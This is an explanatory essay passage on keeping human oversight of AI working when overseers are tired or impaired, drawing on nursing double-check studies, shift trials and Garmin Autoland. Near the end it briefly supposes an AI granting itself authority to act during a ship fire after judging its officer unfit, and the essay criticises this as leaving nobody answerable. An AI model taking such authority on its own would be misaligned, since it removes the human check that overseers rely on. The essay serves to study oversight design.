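One alternative to improving the explanation is to wait until someone in better condition can read it. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000 units (all numbers here are invented).

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 50 |
| Impaired overseer | 50% | 25 |
| Rested overseer | 80% | 10 |

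Waiting for the rested overseer saves 15, so pausing pays only if the delay costs less than that. In general, it pays if

D < p × L × (s_rested − s_impaired)

where D is the cost of the delay, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the cost of an error, and each s is the share of errors that person catches.

Suppose an AI agent asks a tired engineer at 2 a.m. to approve a new version of a booking website. A rested colleague starts work at 8 a.m., and each hour of delay does one unit of harm, so waiting for the colleague does six. The engineer should wait if the expected harm from deciding while tired is greater than that.

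Now suppose a fire breaks out in a ship's engine room. An AI tool recommends flooding the room with carbon dioxide, which would smother the fire but kill anyone still inside. The officer in charge has been awake for 24 hours. The first minute of delay does 5 units of harm and each further minute does twice as much as the one before, so a two-minute delay does 15. The tired officer has to decide unless a rested one can take over within two minutes.

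Not every software deployment can wait. If the new version closes a security hole that attackers are already using, the engineer's position is closer to the officer's. The colleague who is supposed to be rested may also have just been woken by the call. If that person catches only 60% of errors, waiting saves 5 instead of 15, and the six-hour delay is no longer worthwhile. If the colleague is rested and an error would cost 10,000, a delay costing up to 150 would be worthwhile.

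Pausing also requires a safe state, which designers have to build in advance. British nuclear regulators generally expect a reactor's safety systems to cope for about 30 minutes after a fault without anyone acting, which gives a frightened operator time to think. But a reactor can still become dangerous after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat, and three melted down after the tsunami knocked out the cooling. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could similarly leave customers' records split between two systems. Breaking the work into small steps, each of which leaves the database usable, would make a pause much safer.

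### Asking fewer questions

An overseer who gets fewer requests has more attention for each. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act alone, having software check whatever doesn't need human judgement, and reviewing work in batches. If the engineer saw all forty deletions in one list, the one with the wrong customers might stand out, although that is a guess.

Some evidence from nursing suggests that fewer checks can be better. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, and for these, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Nurses could choose whether to double-check the rest. They did so for about a quarter, and the odds of an error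 were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they see a reason to, but nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so dropping the useless ones would free a lot of time.

Sending the overseer fewer requests is risky because nobody sees the errors in the rest. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 10 of them wrong, and a tired overseer who reads them all catches five. A new rule lets 150 requests through automatically, including two of the wrong ones. The overseer now has to catch five of the remaining eight to do as well as before. The rule is worthwhile only if the lighter load raises the share of errors they catch from 50% to more than 63%.

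### Whether two reviewers check independently

If two impaired overseers each catch half the errors, independently of each other, together they catch three-quarters. The expected loss drops from 25 to 12.5, nearly as low as with one rested overseer. Engineers use the same reasoning when they install backup parts. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) gives the example of a part that fails one time in ten, where two independent parts would both fail one time in a hundred.

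People rarely check so independently. In the children's hospital, almost all of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check got one, but only 36 (1.0%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The observers worked only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., so they didn't see overnight checks.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, another study of children's wards, describes such checks as "performative at best". One nurse said a dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or weaken checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. They also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.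 A rested junior could therefore fail to provide a real check on an exhausted senior doctor.

People can check less when they believe a partner is also checking, even if the two never talk. Cymek and colleagues had 36 people supervise a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. The automation made 144 diagnoses, which participants could verify by opening the underlying readings. People who thought they were working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those who believed a partner was checking the same diagnoses fully checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. They would have covered roughly 137 if each had independently checked as many as the people working alone.

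A later pair of experiments, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), found that people with a partner detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that pairs did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. An organisation with two overseers should therefore record what each one catches. None of these experiments was designed to test impaired people, who might have even more reason to leave the work to a partner.

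An AI reviewer may have the same effect on a human reviewer. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, people who inspected products in a team with a robot found fewer defects, though the task was done in a laboratory and they never worked directly with the robot.

Two diligent reviewers can also miss the same things. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that AI also struggles with the signs of breast cancer that radiologists find hard to diagnose. Two engineers who have been up all night working on the same outage may overlook the same clause. A better second reviewer would be rested, see the evidence before hearing the first reviewer's verdict, and have no stake in the approval.

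### Handover and rotation

A handover replaces the impaired overseer instead of adding a second one. The new overseer is more alert but doesn't know what has happened so far. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 on nine children's hospitals that trained their junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard format. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, but it is fairly good evidence that handover quality matters.

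An impaired overseer is likely to struggle to give a good handover, because sleep loss makes it harder to communicate well and a concussed person may forget what happened an hour ago. The handover should therefore draw on the system's records, with the outgoing overseer adding whatever the records don't show. It is also a good time to provide the AI's full explanation, because the person taking over is alert enough to read it.

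Rotation swaps people on a schedule, so nobody has to notice or admit that they are tired. It requires more than a limit on working hours, because someone has to be ready to take over. In a trial published in 2020, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues tested a version of this in six children's intensive care units. Junior doctors worked either a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more, or one with shifts capped at 16 hours. Serious errors were more frequent on the schedule with shorter shifts, at 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.

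This is probably because doctors on the shorter schedule had more patients each, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. After adjustment for patient load, the shorter schedule no longer had more errors. An organisation that shortens its overseers' shifts without hiring more people could likewise give rested overseers more than they can check. Rotation also can't help an overseer who is injured ten minutes into a shift, unless somebody is on standby.

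Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between doing a task with and without AI. This would keep them in practice, which matters because a tired person who has relied on a capable system may struggle to resume manual control.

### Instructions written in advance

Rested people can make some decisions before the emergency, so that the impaired overseer only has to recognise the situation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between interventions that a policy sets in advance and those that the overseer works out on the spot. Surgical crisis checklists are a well-tested example of interventions set in advance.

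On the ship, a rule might allow the officer to release the carbon dioxide once every crew member has answered a roll call. The officer then has to count people instead of weighing lives against the ship. But if one person doesn't answer, they could be trapped in the engine room or asleep in a cabin, and a rule that covers only a full roll call leaves the officer with the hardest version of the decision. Whoever writes the rule could at least specify who decides in that case and how long to search.

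These instructions should also cover when to pause, because an engineer at 4 a.m. shouldn't have to estimate the harm a delay would do. Someone can write down during the day that ordinary deployments wait until morning but fixes for security holes under attack don't.

### When the aircraft takes over

Some emergency systems don't need an overseer. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified in 2020, lands a small aircraft if the pilot can't. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also start by itself after detecting erratic flying or making an emergency descent. In both cases, it first checks whether the pilot responds. It then sends a distress call, waits 25 seconds so that air traffic controllers can move other aircraft, and flies to an airport it has chosen.

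The displays change as well, because the reader may now be a frightened passenger who has never flown a plane. According to Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*, the new screens show a simple map, readings labelled "speed" and "altitude", and an instruction to "keep hands and feet away from aircraft controls". Later messages include a reminder to fasten seat belts and, after landing, instructions for opening the door.

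These messages tell passengers what is happening and what they can usefully do. They don't ask passengers to judge the landing plan, which is sensible because passengers couldn't assess it anyway. In *Emergency Autoland*, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) also says that pilots should brief passengers on the system beforehand.

Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, and neither pilot was incapacitated. Two pilots were flying an otherwise empty King Air from Aspen, Colorado, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically and landed the plane at an airport near Denver.

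The company operating the plane said the pilots chose to leave the system on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had dropped. They were ready to take back control if it failed. People who lack oxygen are bad at recognising it, so the pilots' belief that they were fit is weak evidence that they were. But of their options, leaving the system on depended least on their being fit.

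The Autoland system kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" to controllers. That message, written years earlier, stated a diagnosis the system couldn't confirm. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) at first repeated it and later corrected it. "Cabin pressure lost, automatic landing in progress" would have been accurate whatever condition the pilots were in.

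*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded real-world activation as of October 2026. One safe landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but not how often it would. Autoland can't detect other traffic or a closed runway, and it doesn't follow controllers' instructions. If it loses its GPS signal, it flies straight ahead and doesn't try to land until the signal returns.

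### Stopping and approving

An impaired overseer could lose the power to stop the system, the power to approve irreversible acts, or both. There is a good case for treating these powers differently. Stopping an agent takes only a suspicion that something is wrong, and if the agent has a safe state, a mistaken stop only causes a delay. Approving a permanent deletion requires the overseer to understand it, and nobody can undo a mistake. In the invented numbers, stopping the website deployment until morning means a loss of 6, while a wrong approval means a loss of 1,000.

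A reasonable default is therefore to let impaired overseers keep the stop function, which the EU's AI Act already requires for high-risk systems, but have a rested person approve irreversible acts. This also fits the way doctors assess capacity, one decision at a time, so an overseer can be fit to press stop but unfit to approve a deletion.

The default works badly where stopping means taking over. AVweb's *Garmin Announces Emergency Autoland* says that people on board can disconnect Autoland at any time with the autopilot switch. If a pilot short of oxygen in icy cloud does this, someone then has to fly the plane by hand. But Autoland can't detect a truck on the runway, and without the switch a healthy pilot couldn't take over to avoid it. Designers could require a second, deliberate press before Autoland hands back control, though a test would have to show that this didn't delay a pilot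 who needed control at once.

A more basic objection to taking authority from an unfit overseer is that it gives that authority to the machine. If the AI goes ahead whenever the overseer is unfit to approve, fatigue removes the human check. If software decides who is unfit, a faulty or hacked sensor could prevent an overseer from refusing. The best protection is to pass approval to another person and have the system wait if nobody is available. Overseers should also be able to challenge a software assessment that they are impaired.

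That answer works for the website but not for the ship, where waiting lets the fire spread. With no rested officer available, the choice is between an impaired human check and none. In the earlier table, the expected loss is 25 with the officer and 50 if the AI acts alone, but those figures leave out the good recommendations that an impaired officer refuses. Suppose the officer wrongly refuses 10% of them, and each refusal causes a loss of 400. That raises the expected loss with the officer by 38, to 63, so letting the AI act alone would be better on average.

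So the objection can't rule out automatic action entirely, but it does affect who should authorise it. The ship's owners and regulators could decide beforehand, while rested and with real data, which narrow emergencies justify letting the AI act without approval, and they would be answerable for that choice. If the AI instead gave itself that authority during the fire because it had judged the officer unfit, nobody would be answerable for the decision.

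### Approvals without a real choice

An organisation might instead leave the impaired overseer in charge but remove the dangerous options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 online participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, for example because of bad weather. They had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to account for.

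Participants with only one available action made the best decisions, but they felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to causing it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six and made no better decisions. In this experiment, restricting the options improved safety only when it left no choice between actions. Participants could still reject the single action, but across the experiment people rejected everything in under 2% of cases.

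It is less clear whether they blamed the AI instead. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that views of the AI's responsibility didn't change with the number of options, but their results include a significant difference between one option and six. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and it didn't test fatigue.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An exhausted engineer who faces a single "approve" button, with no way to refuse or call for help, meets neither part of the tracing condition. The system's behaviour traces instead to whoever designed the screen and drew up the rota.

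*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", meaning that the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. The engineer's name on the approval may then mainly give the organisation someone to blame. But an engineer who could have called a rested colleague, and instead hid that they had been up all night, had a choice and should answer for it.

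An organisation could respond to the finding about two options by adding a second button that makes no practical difference. Overseers might then feel responsible again without having any more control, a risk Faas and colleagues also raise. A record of each approval should therefore include which other actions were available, who removed those that weren't, and whether a rested person could be reached.
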